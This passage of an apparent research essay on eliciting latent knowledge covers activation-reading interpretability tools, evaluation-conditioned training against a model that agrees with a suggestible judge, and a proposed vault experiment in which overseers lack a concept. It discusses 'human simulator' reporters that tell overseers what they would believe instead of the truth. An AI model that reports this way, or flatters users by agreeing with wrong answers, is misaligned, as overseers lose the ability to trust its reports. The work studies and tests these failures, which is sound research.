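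Other tools have a narrower vocabulary. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers as words or parts of words from the model's own vocabulary, so a concept with no word of its own could appear only as a mixture of other words, if at all. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens and report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

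*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Turning activations into text has proved more tractable than explaining a network completely. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

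### Training with a description of the evaluator

The experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* change the training prompts rather than the activations. Each prompt describes whoever is judging the answer, so the model learns how its answers should vary with the judge. After training, the researchers describe a better judge than any in the training prompts. In effect, they train an evaluation simulator on purpose and then prompt it to simulate someone who makes no mistakes.

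In the first experiment, researchers trained a small Llama model to write political articles from four points of view, two progressive and two conservative. Each prompt stated the point of view. The researchers then asked the model for unbiased articles, and an automated judge rated 64.8% of them even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without the point of view in the prompts. The model had scored 82.0% before training, so stating the point of view prevented only part of the drop caused by the biased articles.

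The second experiment is closer to ELK because it has definite right answers. A model had to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for pointing this out and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* was the judge's "suggestibility". During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and each prompt included its value. After training, the researchers told the model that the judge was not suggestible at all.

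| | No description | Mismatched descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The improvement came from six of nine training runs. In the other three, the model kept agreeing with the user about as much as it had before training.

The range of *s* matters a great deal. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model earned more reward by correcting the user than by agreeing. Training therefore already rewarded the truth in half of the range, and moving to a judge with no suggestibility was a fairly small change. In the vault, by contrast, no judge in the training data would have rewarded the right answer about the transistor effect. The model would have to work out what a judge with concepts nobody has would say. It might do that by consulting its own beliefs, or by imagining a very careful human expert,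 who would also be fooled.

### Whether different models share concepts

If capable systems all arrive at the same concepts, overseers may rarely lack one that matters. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave pictures to image models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both kinds of model. The overlap was greater for more capable language models, but it reached only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement.

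In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) challenged the evidence that different models' representations converge. They found that common measures of similarity tend to rise with the size of the networks, whatever the networks have learned. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but different models still tended to place the same items near each other. This overlap might help someone guess which parts of two models correspond, but it falls well short of a function that translates one model's state into the other's.

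Attempts to make one model describe another's activations have had mixed results. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model to describe the activations of a Llama model, and it answered between 0% and 20% of questions correctly, depending on the subject. A Llama model doing the same task scored between 41% and 84%. The Ministral model's low scores may be due to the training method rather than a difference in concepts. Karvonen and colleagues cite two other projects in which models successfully described a different model's activations, although one of the projects found that models explain themselves better.

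Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire makes a more optimistic claim. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron-level units examined have one main job. If this holds up, it weakens the worry from 2021 that people might not recognise a capable model's working parts as abstractions at all. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the work an important contribution but thinks people have overstated it, partly because the 90% isn't directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier research.

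Even strong convergence among these models would be only weak evidence about the vault. They learned mostly from text and pictures made by people, so they could share human concepts just because those concepts are in the data. A predictor trained on years of raw sensor readings would be much less likely to use them. The chess network whose deeper layers encoded fewer human ideas may be a better guide to such a predictor than any language model.

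### A test with a concept missing

These experiments mostly test selection, meaning whether a method finds the model's own belief when something else would fit the training equally well. The researchers could always name what they had hidden, and nobody was in the position of an overseer who lacks the relevant concept. Testing the effect of a missing concept requires overseers who lack it, a predictor that has it, and experimenters who know the right answers. Researchers could create these conditions with an invented law of nature.

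The experimenters would build a simulated vault in which everything behaves normally except that certain harmless-looking actions freeze the camera's picture. They would train a predictor on raw sensor readings and give it no text, so that it couldn't pick up human concepts that way. Some readings, such as the result of a jeweller's inspection, would have to depend on the diamond long after a theft, so that the predictor had to keep track of the diamond. The experimenters could then confirm that it had learned the law by checking its forecasts of those inspections.

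The overseers would be people who understand the vault but have never heard of the law. They would label ordinary cases, and the experimenters would use those labels to train a reporter with whatever method they wanted to test. The final questions would all be about thefts the overseers would miss. A direct translator would answer nearly all of them correctly, while a human simulator would get every one wrong.

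A low score alone wouldn't show that the missing concept caused it, because human simulators also arise when no concept is missing. The experimenters would need other versions of the vault in which the overseers are wrong just as often but for a different reason.

| Version | Why the overseers miss the theft | What would correct them |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden camera | The predictor sees footage that they don't | The missing footage |
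| Known faults | They have time to check only three of a hundred possible faults | More time |
| Invented law | They have never conceived of the mechanism | A new concept |

If a method did equally well in all three versions, the overseer's lack of the concept would add no difficulty of its own for that method. If it did well in the first two and failed in the third, the failure would be due to the missing concept.

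The experimenters could confirm that the overseers were unaware of the law, without revealing it to them, by using Schipper's betting test with a condition about the frozen picture in the fine print.

This first version still has a simple translation, since the predictor probably has some quantity that represents the diamond. To test ontology mismatch as well, the experimenters could build the world out of small cells, as in the Game of Life, so that a diamond is only a pattern of cells, which the predictor may never represent as one thing. They could then vary the law and the cells separately and measure how much difficulty each adds.

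A version for language models could pair models whose training data ends at different dates, as Li and colleagues suggest. The older model would be the verbalizer, and would describe the activations of a newer model whose training data covered a later discovery. The verbalizer would lack the concept, but the experimenters could look up the answer. Both models would have to come from the same family, because describing another family's activations may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing concept. Each question, such as whether a patient will recover, would have to use only concepts the older model has, but its answer would have to depend on the discovery.
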